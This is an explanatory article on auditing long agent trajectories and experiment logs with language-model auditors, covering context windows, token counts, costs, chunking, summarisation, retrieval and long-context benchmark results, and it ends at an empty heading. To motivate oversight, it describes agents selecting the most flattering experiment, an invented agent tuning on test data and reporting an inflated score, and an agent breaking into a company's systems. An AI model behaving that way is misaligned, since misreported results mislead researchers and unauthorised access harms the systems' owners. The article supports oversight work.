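# Auditing long agent trajectories and experiment logs with language models

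## What the record of an automated research run contains

In an automated research run, a software agent carries out research with little human help. The agent consists of a large language model and a program that executes the commands and code the model writes. The program returns the output to the model, which then chooses what to do next. Over hours or days, an agent can read papers, write and debug code, train other models, compare their scores and draft a manuscript. Everything the run saves along the way makes up its record. Checking whether the manuscript deserves trust requires examining that record, which can be longer than many novels combined, so researchers have begun to give the reading to a second language model. This second model, together with any search or file tools it has, is called the auditor.

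### The parts of a record

The trajectory, or trace, is the ordered part of the record. It consists of steps. A step is usually one action and its result, plus the reasoning behind the action if the model's provider exposes it, which many do not. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, points out that the real mistake may happen in hidden reasoning and become visible only in a later action. The results of actions, or tool outputs, can be very long. They may include the text of a web page, the contents of a file or an error message of several hundred lines.

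The rest of the record consists of files. Agents often rewrite their scripts during a run, so there may be five versions of one program, only one of which produced the final numbers. Configuration files set the learning rate, the random seed and the paths to the data. Training logs list the loss and the scores at regular intervals, often in thousands of nearly identical lines. Result files hold the scores of each experiment, including those left out of the manuscript. Raj and colleagues collected such records for 50 failed runs of coding agents in MegaRCA-Mix. Each record has the raw trajectory, the configuration of the trial, the agent's own logs, the output of the program that checked the answer, and the files left in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent worked. Most have nothing like a manuscript because they come from test runs, but the other parts are much the same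 as in a research project.

The paper that an automated run produces is a poor basis for an audit on its own. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compares auditors who had only the paper with auditors who also had the run's logs and code. Those with the logs and code did significantly better on all four kinds of research flaw tested, both in accuracy and in F1, a score that combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reported flaws that are real. In post-hoc selection, one of the four, an agent runs many experiments and reports only the most flattering one. Its paper can describe that experiment without error, and only the logs show the others.

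The format of the record matters too. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what software does. OpenTelemetry stores a run as spans. Each span is one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and can contain other spans, so an auditor reading the file from top to bottom has to work out which action belongs under which. Spans are also large. TRAIL's traces come from two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that require web search and other tools) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects). Dividing the average trace length by the average number of spans gives about 35,000 tokens per span for GAIA and 19,000 for SWE-bench.

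### Tokens and context windows

A token is the unit in which a language model reads text. It can be a character, part of a word or a short whole word. Google estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are about 60–80 English words. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token, but the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which differs between models. According to Anthropic, a million tokens is about 750,000 words on its earlier models but about 555,000 on the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, so the same text takes about 35% more tokens on the new tokenizer. Code and logs often have even fewer words per token because they contain brackets, paths and long numbers.

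The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once, and the record has to share it with other content. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the instructions, the tool definitions, every tool result and the model's own output, including its reasoning, all count toward the limit, and the service rejects an input that exceeds it.

By October 2026 a context window of about a million tokens had become normal. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four current Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship, with up to 922,000 for input, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives up to a million. The product a model is used in can lower the limit. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.8 has 500,000 tokens in the chat application and a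 million in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The chat application also summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, if the user has code execution switched on. An auditor working there may have only a summary of the first half of a record by the time it reaches the second.

Some providers also charge more per token for long inputs. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. Reading a 300,000-token record in one request therefore costs $6, excluding output. Two requests of 150,000 tokens each would cost $3 in total, so price is a reason to divide records, separate from accuracy. Anthropic bills long requests to its million-token models at the standard rate, so dividing records does not bring this saving there.

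A model may not use all of a record, even if the record fits in its context window. For each token of its answer, a standard model weights the preceding tokens and draws most on those with the largest weights. The few decisive tokens have to stand out from hundreds of thousands of others, many of which look similar. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. Google Cloud's *Long context*, however, advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window.

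Both claims come from vendors, and they could both be true. Retrieval here means finding a passage that the question describes. An auditor usually has no such description, because nobody yet knows what went wrong. Effective context length is therefore defined for a model and a task together, as the input length up to which the model still performs the task to a stated standard. A model may have an effective length of a million tokens for finding a quoted sentence and a far shorter one for finding an error. On TRAIL, the best of eight models correctly named both the place and the type of an error only 11% of the time, and scores fell as the traces got longer.

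### Measured sizes

Deshpande and colleagues counted the tokens in their raw traces with the tokenizer of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025:

| TRAIL traces | Shortest | Mean | Standard deviation | Longest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 20,940 | 286,850 | 768,850 | 7,500,000 |
| SWE-bench | 120,400 | 616,920 | 473,050 | 2,050,000 |

The mean length of a SWE-bench trace rises to about 728,000 tokens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tokenizer. The average GAIA or SWE-bench trace fits in a current context window, but the longest GAIA trace is more than seven times as long as the largest window allows.

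Averages are a bad guide to the typical trace, though. Raj and colleagues give a median of 100,000 tokens for TRAIL as a whole, whereas the two means in the table, weighted by the number of traces, come to about 356,000. Different tokenizers could account for a difference of perhaps a third, but not a factor of three and a half. The rest comes from a few very long traces. The GAIA trace of 7.5 million tokens adds about 64,000 to the mean of the 118 GAIA traces, but making it even longer would not change the median. Even the shortest SWE-bench trace has more than 100,000 tokens, so the half of TRAIL at or below the median must consist of GAIA traces, 74 of the 118. Most GAIA traces are therefore no more than about a third as long as the GAIA average.

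The median record in MegaRCA-Mix is 286,000 tokens long. That is almost exactly TRAIL's mean for GAIA, but MegaRCA-Mix's records are generally much longer, since half of them exceed that length. In the largest third, the median log size is 3.4 megabytes, or very roughly 900,000 tokens at the collection's usual ratio of bytes to tokens, which just about fills the input limit of GPT-6 Astra. Other collections that researchers use to test auditors have far shorter records. By the same count, the median is 39,000 tokens for TELBench, 7,200 for AgentRx and 2,400 for Who&When. Good results on AgentRx and Who&When are weak evidence of how well an auditor handles records a hundred times longer.

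People also have trouble with this much text. TRAIL's annotators spent an average of 30 minutes on a GAIA trace and 40 on one from SWE-bench, and several rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours. An annotator who read 617,000 tokens in 40 minutes would be reading about 15,000 tokens a minute. Nobody reads that fast, so the annotators must have skipped much of the raw text. They were probably right to do so, but their labels may also be missing errors. After an agent driven by OpenAI models broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse. Raj and colleagues report that they went over the record repeatedly, and on each pass found evidence they had missed before.

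### What an auditor is asked

The person who commissions an audit wants to know whether there is an error, where it began, and whether it affects the result.

Knowing only that a trace contains an error is often of little use. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 144 of their 148 traces, with 841 errors in all, or between five and six per trace. An auditor that answered "yes" for every trace would be right 97% of the time but would not help anyone find the errors.

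Localisation means naming the step or span where an error lies, which requires deciding where the error begins. Raj and colleagues look for the root cause, which they define as the first divergence from a correct execution. A stricter notion is the critical error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. The two are different steps when an agent makes a mistake, recovers, and later makes another that it does not recover from.

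An error's effect on the result matters because most records contain many small faults. TRAIL's annotators graded each error as low, medium or high in impact. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total, and about 44% of these had low impact. An auditor that lists every error will put one that invalidates the conclusion alongside trivial ones, such as a badly printed directory listing.

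A research run can contain a serious error and still finish without any failure and with an excellent score. These collections mostly avoid this complication. MegaRCA-Mix, for example, consists of runs that failed, so its auditors work back from a known failure.

### An example: one error in four places

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a classifier and report its accuracy. The data are divided, as usual, into a training split to fit the model, a validation split to choose between settings, and a test split to measure the final result. The record of the run is 300,000 tokens long, and four passages in it matter.

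| Position (token) | What stands there | Why it looks right |
|---:|---|---|
| 4,000 | The instruction to tune only on validation data | It is a sound and ordinary rule |
| 90,000 | A helper file with a function that loads the test split | The final measurement needs such a function |
| 170,000 | A parameter sweep (a series of trials with different settings) that calls this function to score each setting | Sweeps always call some function to load data |
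| 290,000 | The reported score of the best setting on the test split | A test score is what the user asked for |

The agent has chosen its settings on the test split, so the reported score is too high, by an amount that depends on the sweep. Suppose the sweep covers 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test split has 1,000 examples. Chance alone spreads the measured scores with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 20 independent draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent would report about 82.4%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the settings are scored on the same test examples and their scores are correlated. If the manuscript claims an improvement of two points over earlier work, the error could still account for much of it.

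Even when the whole story is known, people can disagree about where the error occurred. The sweep at 170,000 is the first action that breaks the rule. But the violation would not have happened if the helper at 90,000 had loaded the validation split, so someone looking for the earliest step whose correction saves the run could reasonably choose that one.

The record would fit easily into any of the million-token windows above, but an auditor can still miss a detail in a long input. A single file path, perhaps ten tokens out of 300,000, may be all that reveals the problem with the helper in otherwise unremarkable code.

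An auditor can also lose track of how files are connected. If the function has a neutral name such as "load_eval_data", the sweep script doesn't show which split it loads. That information is in another file, which the auditor may never open or may no longer connect with the script. Raj and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent had to schedule an event, invite a friend and respond to his reply. No reply came, and the run failed. From the trajectory alone, the auditor (Claude Opus 4.8) concluded that the agent was to blame because it had given up after about three seconds. The auditor then opened the previously unread configuration file and console log. The three seconds were real time, but the agent had waited the full 180 seconds in the simulation and the environment had sent nothing, so the auditor blamed the environment instead.

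The remaining difficulty is that the relevant events are far apart in the record. In the invented run, 166,000 tokens separate the rule from the sweep that breaks it, and another 120,000 separate the sweep from the score. An auditor that starts from the score finds only a slightly better number than it should be, with no clear symptom to trace back. Starting from the rule instead means keeping track of it through everything the agent did afterwards, most of which complied.

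## Calculating what dividing, summarising and searching must lose

An auditor that doesn't read the whole record at once can divide it, summarise it or search it. Each method loses something, whichever model does the reading, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much. The calculations below use the invented 300,000-token record, in which an agent tunes a classifier on the test split and the evidence appears at tokens 4,000, 90,000, 170,000 and 290,000. The success rates, such as 0.8, are illustrative, not measured.

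### Dividing the record

Chunking cuts the record into pieces of W tokens, which a model reads separately. Neighbouring pieces usually overlap by o tokens, so that a short passage on a boundary appears whole in one of them. A new piece therefore starts every s = W − o tokens. Two facts that lie d tokens apart share a piece if the earlier one falls in the first W − d tokens of some piece. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between one start and the next, the probability of sharing is

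min(1, max(0, (W − d) / s)).

| Piece / overlap (tokens) | Pieces in the record | d = 5,000 | d = 15,000 | d = 80,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 / 2,000 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 50,000 / 5,000 | 7 | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 100,000 / 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

Facts are points in this formula. Real passages have a length, which adds to d, so the true probabilities are slightly lower.

Of the four relevant passages in the invented record, the closest two, the helper and the sweep, are 80,000 tokens apart. With 20,000-token pieces, the rule ends up in piece 1, the helper in the overlap of pieces 5 and 6, the sweep in piece 10 and the score in piece 17, so no piece contains two of them. Only an overlap of at least 80,000 tokens guarantees that the helper and the sweep share a piece. Pieces of 100,000 tokens starting every 20,000 would overlap by that much, but the auditor would have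 to read 11 of them, a total of 1.1 million tokens, which is almost four times the length of the record.

The auditor could also read several pieces together. Reading every pair of the 17 pieces takes 136 requests and about 5.3 million tokens, and reading every triple takes 680 requests and about 40 million. At GPT-6 Astra's basic rate of $10 per million input tokens, the pairs cost about $53 and the triples about $400. Reading the whole record once costs $6, even at the doubled rate for such a long request. Pairs may be enough here, because the rule is short and the auditor can copy it into the instructions for every request, which leaves only the helper and the sweep to be read together. Copying works for the user's instructions, which are obviously important, but not for a decisive remark in the middle of the run.

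Another method is to read each piece once and combine the notes. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split the score of such a system into three factors: the share of the ideal score that perfect notes in the prescribed form would still allow, the share that survives merging the notes, and the share that survives mistakes in reading the pieces. The factors multiply, so if each is 0.9, the system keeps 0.73 of the ideal score.

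Whether the merged answer is correct can depend on what the notes record. One task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each reading returns only the second-smallest number in its piece, the merged answer can be wrong, but the two smallest from each piece are always enough. For the invented record, each reading would have to list every function that loads data, the file it opens and every place that calls it. Merging these lists would expose the error. But an auditor would ask for them only if it already suspected a data-loading error, and finding another kind of error would require a different list.

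Xu and colleagues also prove that dividing beats a single reading beyond some length if the single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per piece stays bounded. The second condition is doubtful in an audit, where missing one connection between pieces can mean missing the whole finding. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect", and better models don't remove it.

### Summarising before the question is known

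A summary written before anyone knows the question cannot contain more information about the answer than the record does. This is the data-processing inequality from information theory, I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X), where X is the record, Z the summary, A the answer, and I the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It holds because anyone with the record could write the same summary and draw the same conclusion from it, so a perfect reader is never worse off with the record. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this argument to compare one model that has the full context with several that pass messages to each other.

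A summary can leave out much of a trajectory without losing anything the remaining work needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has explored a timezone bug in one of six ways. The remaining work depends only on which file to edit and whether the returned date should carry a timezone. The six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent can keep two bits and forget everything else.

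An auditor has no such short list of later questions. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the history consists of n independent yes-or-no facts and the question asks for one of them. A writer that knows the question needs to save only one bit, but one that doesn't has to save all n. Otherwise two different histories would produce the same summary, and some question would get a wrong answer for one of them. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) explains that the summary still has to grow in proportion to n even if the reader may be wrong a third of the time.

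*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) says that a summary written without knowing the question needs far fewer extra bits, only as many as it takes to say which question it is. The yes-or-no example doesn't fit this. With eight facts, naming the question takes three bits, but the summary needs seven extra bits. With 1,000 facts, naming the question takes about ten bits, but the summary needs 999 extra. Telling the summariser what to look for should therefore help a lot, and *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) found that it did, mostly on synthetic prompts.

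The hard part of summarising for an audit is choosing what to keep, and length is rarely the constraint. Naming one of 1,000 steps takes about ten bits, far less than a paragraph can hold. In one test by Mehrotra and colleagues, a memory had room for all 16 earlier results that the next steps could need, but it kept the 16 most recently used instead. Accuracy was 41%, compared with 93% when the memory kept the right ones.

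Suppose each level of summarising keeps a given detail with probability 0.8. The detail then survives two levels with probability 0.8² = 0.64. If the four details in the example survive independently, all four reach the top with probability 0.64⁴, or about 0.17. Two levels is realistic for this record, because summaries a tenth as long as their source shrink it to 30,000 tokens and then to 3,000.

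The figure of 0.17 assumes that the four details are kept or lost independently, which is the weakest assumption here. A summariser that detects the problem will keep all four, and one that misses it may drop the helper and the sweep together. Without independence, the probability that all four survive can be anywhere from zero, if the losses overlap as little as possible, to 0.64, if the details are always kept or lost together.

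The four details are also unlikely to survive at equal rates, and assuming that they do overestimates the chance of keeping them all, because for a given average the product of several probabilities is largest when they are equal. Suppose the score survives a level with probability 0.99, the rule with 0.95, the sweep with 0.9 and the file path in the helper with 0.36. The average is still 0.8, but the probability that all four survive two levels falls to 0.09. Summaries easily drop details such as file paths. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists exact values, rejected options, negations, units and timestamps among the inconspicuous details that later questions often depend on.

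The rate may also change from level to level. At a constant rate of 0.8, the total loss is 20% after one level, 36% after two and 49% after three, so each level adds less than the one before. Colaco and Lahjouji instead expect errors to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds when the summariser cannot go back to the source.

Summaries can be wrong as well as incomplete. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that condense documents for a larger model. Of the errors in condensing, 36% were wrong answers, 33% were missing answers and 30% were missing details. A wrong statement is probably worse for an auditor than an omission, because the auditor then has no reason to look further.

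The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a summariser that keeps exactly what matters. "The sweep chose its settings on the test split" preserves the main finding in nine words. But a summariser must find the error before it can write this sentence, and it must do so at the lowest level, where each reading covers 20,000 tokens and contains only one of the four passages.

Summaries can also help, because the inequality applies to perfect readers and real ones have limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. Processing can make information usable for a limited reader, even though it adds none. Tran and Kiela accept that this applies to long contexts. Once a model makes poor use of a long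 text, the inequality no longer determines whether it will do better or worse than a reader of summaries.

He and colleagues observed such a gain on questions about synthetic patient histories, where OpenAI's GPT-4o was four percentage points more accurate with summaries from models of 7–8 billion parameters than with the full text. On financial reports, accuracy with summaries was 97% of the full-text accuracy. In both cases, the summariser was given the question.

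### Retrieving passages

Retrieval leaves the record intact and selects the parts that match a query. If a search finds each of four needed passages with probability 0.8, and the misses are independent, it finds all four with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If the misses are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how often they coincide.

Even the 0.8 is too high if the auditor doesn't know what to search for. In the invented record, searching for "validation" would find the rule, and searching for "accuracy" would find the score. But an auditor has no reason to search for "load_eval_data" until it has seen the sweep that calls this helper, so if it misses the sweep, it will probably miss the helper too.

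The calculations for summaries leave out one advantage of retrieval. Lin and colleagues describe an archive with N addresses, one of which holds the answer. A reader needs (N + 1)/2 attempts on average without the address and one attempt with it. For the 17 pieces of the invented record, the address reduces the average from nine readings to one, although it contains no information about the answer itself. A summary line such as "data loading: utils/data.py" is useful in the same way, because it leads the auditor to the file even though it doesn't state which split the function loads. The survival probabilities above therefore apply in full only to an auditor that cannot return to the record.

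Lin and colleagues also tested summaries and retrieval together on LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about chat histories that span dozens of sessions. The model DeepSeek Flash scored 0.39 with a short summary written before the question was asked, 0.41 with retrieved passages and 0.60 with both, evidently because each contained information the other lacked. With the full history, it scored 0.67.

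An auditor can also stop searching too early. Mehrotra and colleagues ran 88 trials in which a model had to reconstruct a missing result by choosing which earlier results to read. It succeeded in 69, always with the smallest possible number of reads. In the other 19, it stopped before it had read everything it needed.

### When a summary can replace the text

Many memory systems for agents store summaries in several layers and search through them. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (Talebirad, Parsaee et al., 2026) describes such systems with three operations. Extraction turns the raw data into small units, such as the steps of a trajectory. Coarsening groups the units and gives each group a representative, which can be a full summary or just a label. Repeating this step produces the higher levels. Traversal picks the units the model will read, given a question and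 a token budget.

By the data-processing inequality, each round of coarsening can lose information about a question that nobody knew at the time, but cannot add any. How much it loses depends on what Talebirad and colleagues call self-sufficiency, the share of a group's information that its representative preserves. If the share is close to 1, the model can search all levels at once and often answer from the summaries alone. If it is close to 0, the representatives only show the model where to look, and it must descend to the units for the answer.

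A summary can preserve most of a text and still lose the part that matters. Talebirad and colleagues give a lower bound on the share of the relevant information that survives:

1 − (1 − SS) / r,

where SS is the self-sufficiency and r is the share of the group's information that bears on the question. If half of the information is relevant, a summary with a self-sufficiency of 0.9 keeps at least 80% of it. Now take a ten-token file path in a 20,000-token piece. If information is proportional to length, r is 0.0005 and the bound is −199, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee even half of the relevant information, the summary would have to preserve 99.975% of the piece.

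Signposts need to carry far less information. To pick the right one of 17 pieces 80% of the time, an auditor needs at least about 2.3 bits of information about where to look, according to the version of Fano's inequality that Talebirad and colleagues use. A label of a few words can hold that much. But errors add up across levels, so a search with a 20% error rate at each of two levels can go wrong up to 40% of the time.

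Top-down search also assumes that a branch with an unpromising summary has nothing useful in it. The helper file is a counterexample, because its summary would probably read something like "data-loading utilities", and an auditor looking for suspicious tuning choices could easily skip that branch. Talebirad and colleagues recommend following more branches when the grouping is poor. They also point out that the steps of a trajectory are linked by cause and effect, whereas most systems group documents by similarity.

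So far, their theory mainly describes systems. They fit eleven existing ones into it but have not run a controlled comparison to test whether matching the search method to the type of summary improves results. Their proofs also require a fixed hierarchy, but many real hierarchies change while the agent works.

### The cost of long readings and the cost of handovers

Dividing a record makes sense only if reading it all at once has drawbacks of its own. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the two approaches in a deliberately simple model. A task is a chain of L steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with a probability ε that can rise with the number of tokens in the context. The model expresses this as a loss of −ln(1 − ε) per step, so that the losses add up.

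A single agent carries everything along, and its context grows by k tokens per step. The extra loss this causes is the attention tax. A chain of fresh agents avoids most of it, but each one starts from a note of s tokens by its predecessor. Whatever harm the note's gaps do is the handoff tax, h. If the loss rises in a straight line with slope λ per token, a fresh agent for every step does better than a single agent when

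L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so dividing the work is better when there are at least 22 transactions. Giving each agent about √(2h / (λk)) steps, between four and five here, is better still. If longer contexts do no harm, a single agent always does at least as well.

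If a detail has a 0.8 chance of surviving a summary, the handoff tax is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If an auditor reads 20,000 tokens per step and the other values are unchanged, handoffs would be worthwhile from the fifth step, at 100,000 tokens. This is only an illustration, because the slope is invented and an audit isn't a chain in which every step has to succeed.

Anchan and Sen tested the effect of length in a pilot with one small model, gpt-oss-20b. They placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before 100 arithmetic problems and made 1,000 calls across five lengths. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%. But an instruction at the top also asked for a final line in a fixed format, and the share of responses without this line rose from 0 to 25.5%. Of the 51 responses that lacked it at the greatest length, 47 had the right number. An auditor could similarly find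 an error but not report it in the format the next program expects. Anchan and Sen suggest repeating the instruction next to the question, but they did not test this.

In a second experiment, the same model worked through ledgers in which some transactions referred to others three to twelve steps earlier. Its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The handoff tax fell from 0.077 with 137-token notes to 0.036 with 183-token notes and 0.015 with 255-token notes. Using the measurements for 183-token notes, Anchan and Sen predicted that fresh agents handling five transactions each would do better than a single agent on ledgers of ten or more transactions.

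| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, fresh agents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Fresh agents did better at every length tested, but the shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the predicted turning point at ten was not tested. The tax is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18 for the middle note length.

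These handovers were also much easier than those in an audit. The instructions told each agent to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Since no transaction referred back more than twelve steps, that covered everything a later agent could need. In the invented record, a note on the piece containing the helper would have to mention it, although it is an ordinary data-loading function that becomes important only 80,000 tokens later.

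## Controlled tests of reading facts from long inputs

The calculations above used a guess for how much a long input lowers accuracy, which controlled tests can measure. A researcher takes a task that models can do with a short input, then changes only the length of the input or the position of the fact that the task depends on, so any fall in accuracy must come from that change. In the best-known design, the needle in a haystack, the model has to find one sentence planted in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Because the researcher planted the answer, a program can grade the results, so these tests can cover inputs too long for human annotators to read.

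A model that reads a long input may miss a fact, or find it only when the passage stating it shares words with the question. It may also find the fact but reason badly with it, or fail to combine many facts into one answer. Different tests measure these failures, and the results differ widely.

### The position of a fact

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a paragraph of Wikipedia. The models received each question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues varied where in the list the passage with the answer appeared.

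Accuracy was highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could fall by more than 20%. The model scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, it scored below 56.1%. A version of the same model with a larger context window had almost exactly the same accuracy at each position.

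Position also affected some models in a second test, which didn't require understanding the text. Models had to return the value stored under a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs. The accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with the larger context window fell to 45.6% at the worst position, while Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every position.

Liu and colleagues tested several possible causes of the U-shaped curve. A standard model reads from left to right, so it processes the data before it reaches the question. Putting the question both before and after the data made all models nearly perfect at looking up keys, but hardly helped with the passages. Training on instructions, which usually come at the start of a prompt, was not the cause either. MPT-30B, an open model, already had the curve before this training, which reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from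 nearly 10 points to about 4. Flan-UL2 can read its input in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points on inputs as long as those in its training, but it was less accurate on facts in the middle of longer ones.

The last result suggests that training data matter. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that training on long texts doesn't teach models that any position can hold crucial information. Its remedy is to train on questions whose answers lie in segments of about 128 tokens, within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. FILM-7B, a small model trained this way, lost far less performance when the relevant information was in the middle of a text.

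The shape of the curve also changed with longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. In the invented record from the earlier sections, a model that followed the 2023 curve would have the most trouble using the helper and the sweep, because they are 30% and 57% of the way through. A model that followed the *HELMET* pattern would be more likely to miss the rule at token 4,000, near the start.

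It is unclear whether either pattern persists in models from 2025 and 2026, since the large recent tests mostly report accuracy by length rather than by position. Repeating the instructions at both ends of the input is an easy precaution. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) did this in its counting tests, following OpenAI's prompting guide.

### Finding one passage among similar ones

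The best models can now easily find a planted sentence in unrelated text, and Google Cloud's retrieval claim is about this kind of task. Finding the target is harder when the surrounding text resembles it, as in a record with five versions of one script and thousands of similar log lines.

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Their retrieval task comes from MRCR, an OpenAI test in which a long conversation contains several similar pieces of writing, such as poems on one topic, and the model must pick out a particular one, such as the second. They used the hardest version, with eight targets.

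*ATLAS* summarises each task by the area under the curve of score against length. If s₀ to sₙ are the scores at the lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ, the summary is

Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ)(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (ℓₙ − ℓ₀).

This average weights all lengths equally, so lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens make up half of the longer range. On the retrieval task, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 out of 100 up to 128,000 tokens and 50 up to a million. Since lengths above 128,000 tokens make up 88% of the longer range, its average over those lengths must have been about 45.

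The same calculation works for the combined score on *ATLAS*'s three basic tasks, which are finding passages, combining facts and multi-step reasoning:

| Model | Average, 8K–128K | Average, 8K–1M | Implied average, 128K–1M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 43.4 | 16.9 | 13.3 |

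The scores of the first four models are within about three points of each other up to 128,000 tokens, but differ by up to 22 points on longer inputs. A test at 128,000 tokens is therefore a poor predictor of which of them could read a record of half a million tokens.

Some of this divergence comes from the size of the context windows. When an input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out its middle. They warn that sudden drops in performance above 128,000 tokens therefore reflect both poor reading and inputs that didn't fit. An auditing tool that shortens records in the same way would remove the helper and the sweep from the invented record before the model saw them.

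Retrieval scores are also a poor guide to how well a model understands code. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between retrieval and code scores at 128,000 tokens was 0.07. GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic tasks at that length but scored 41 out of 100 on questions and repairs in large code repositories. For many models, however, code scores fell less than retrieval scores as inputs grew longer, which is encouraging for audits of code.

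### Finding a passage without matching words

An auditor may be looking for "test data used for tuning" when the evidence is a call to `load_eval_data` and a file path. NoLiMa, a 2025 test, covers this situation by planting a sentence that shares as few words as possible with the question. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of shared words among the known reasons models miss relevant passages.

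Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, removed the matching words altogether. Their input is a list of random strings of letters, about 128,000 tokens long. In the easy task, the model has to find five consecutive strings that contain given letters. In the harder one, it has to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. No particular letters identify these, so the model has to compare each string with its neighbour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high:

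| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five strings with given letters | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Five strings in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Five in order, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near misses next to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Opus's errors in the first row were all refusals to answer. The length is about the same in every row, so it cannot explain the differences. A near miss is a run of five strings with two of the middle ones swapped. Eight near misses spread through the list were enough to make all three models fail, but when the eight were next to the target, the models did at least as well as with no near misses. Perhaps the cluster helps the models locate the target.

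The form of the question also mattered. When Jain and Velingker asked for all sequences with the given letters instead of any one, Gemini's score fell from 93% to 59%, although there was still only one such sequence. GPT-5.4's score fell by only two points. Most audits ask for all the errors in a record, which is the harder kind of question.

The number of tokens is an incomplete measure of length. When allowed longer answers, GPT-5.4 found the ordered run in 92% of lists with 26,000 strings, but in only 10% of lists with 60,000 shorter strings and the same number of tokens. This suggests that a log with many short entries could be harder to search than prose with the same number of tokens.

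Models most often failed because they ran out of the 16,000 tokens allowed for their reasoning and answer. A higher limit helped GPT-5.4, but it still scored lower on the harder tasks than on the easier one. The near misses did less harm in real documents, where Opus's score fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. The collapse to almost zero may therefore be specific to random strings.

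### Using a fact after finding it

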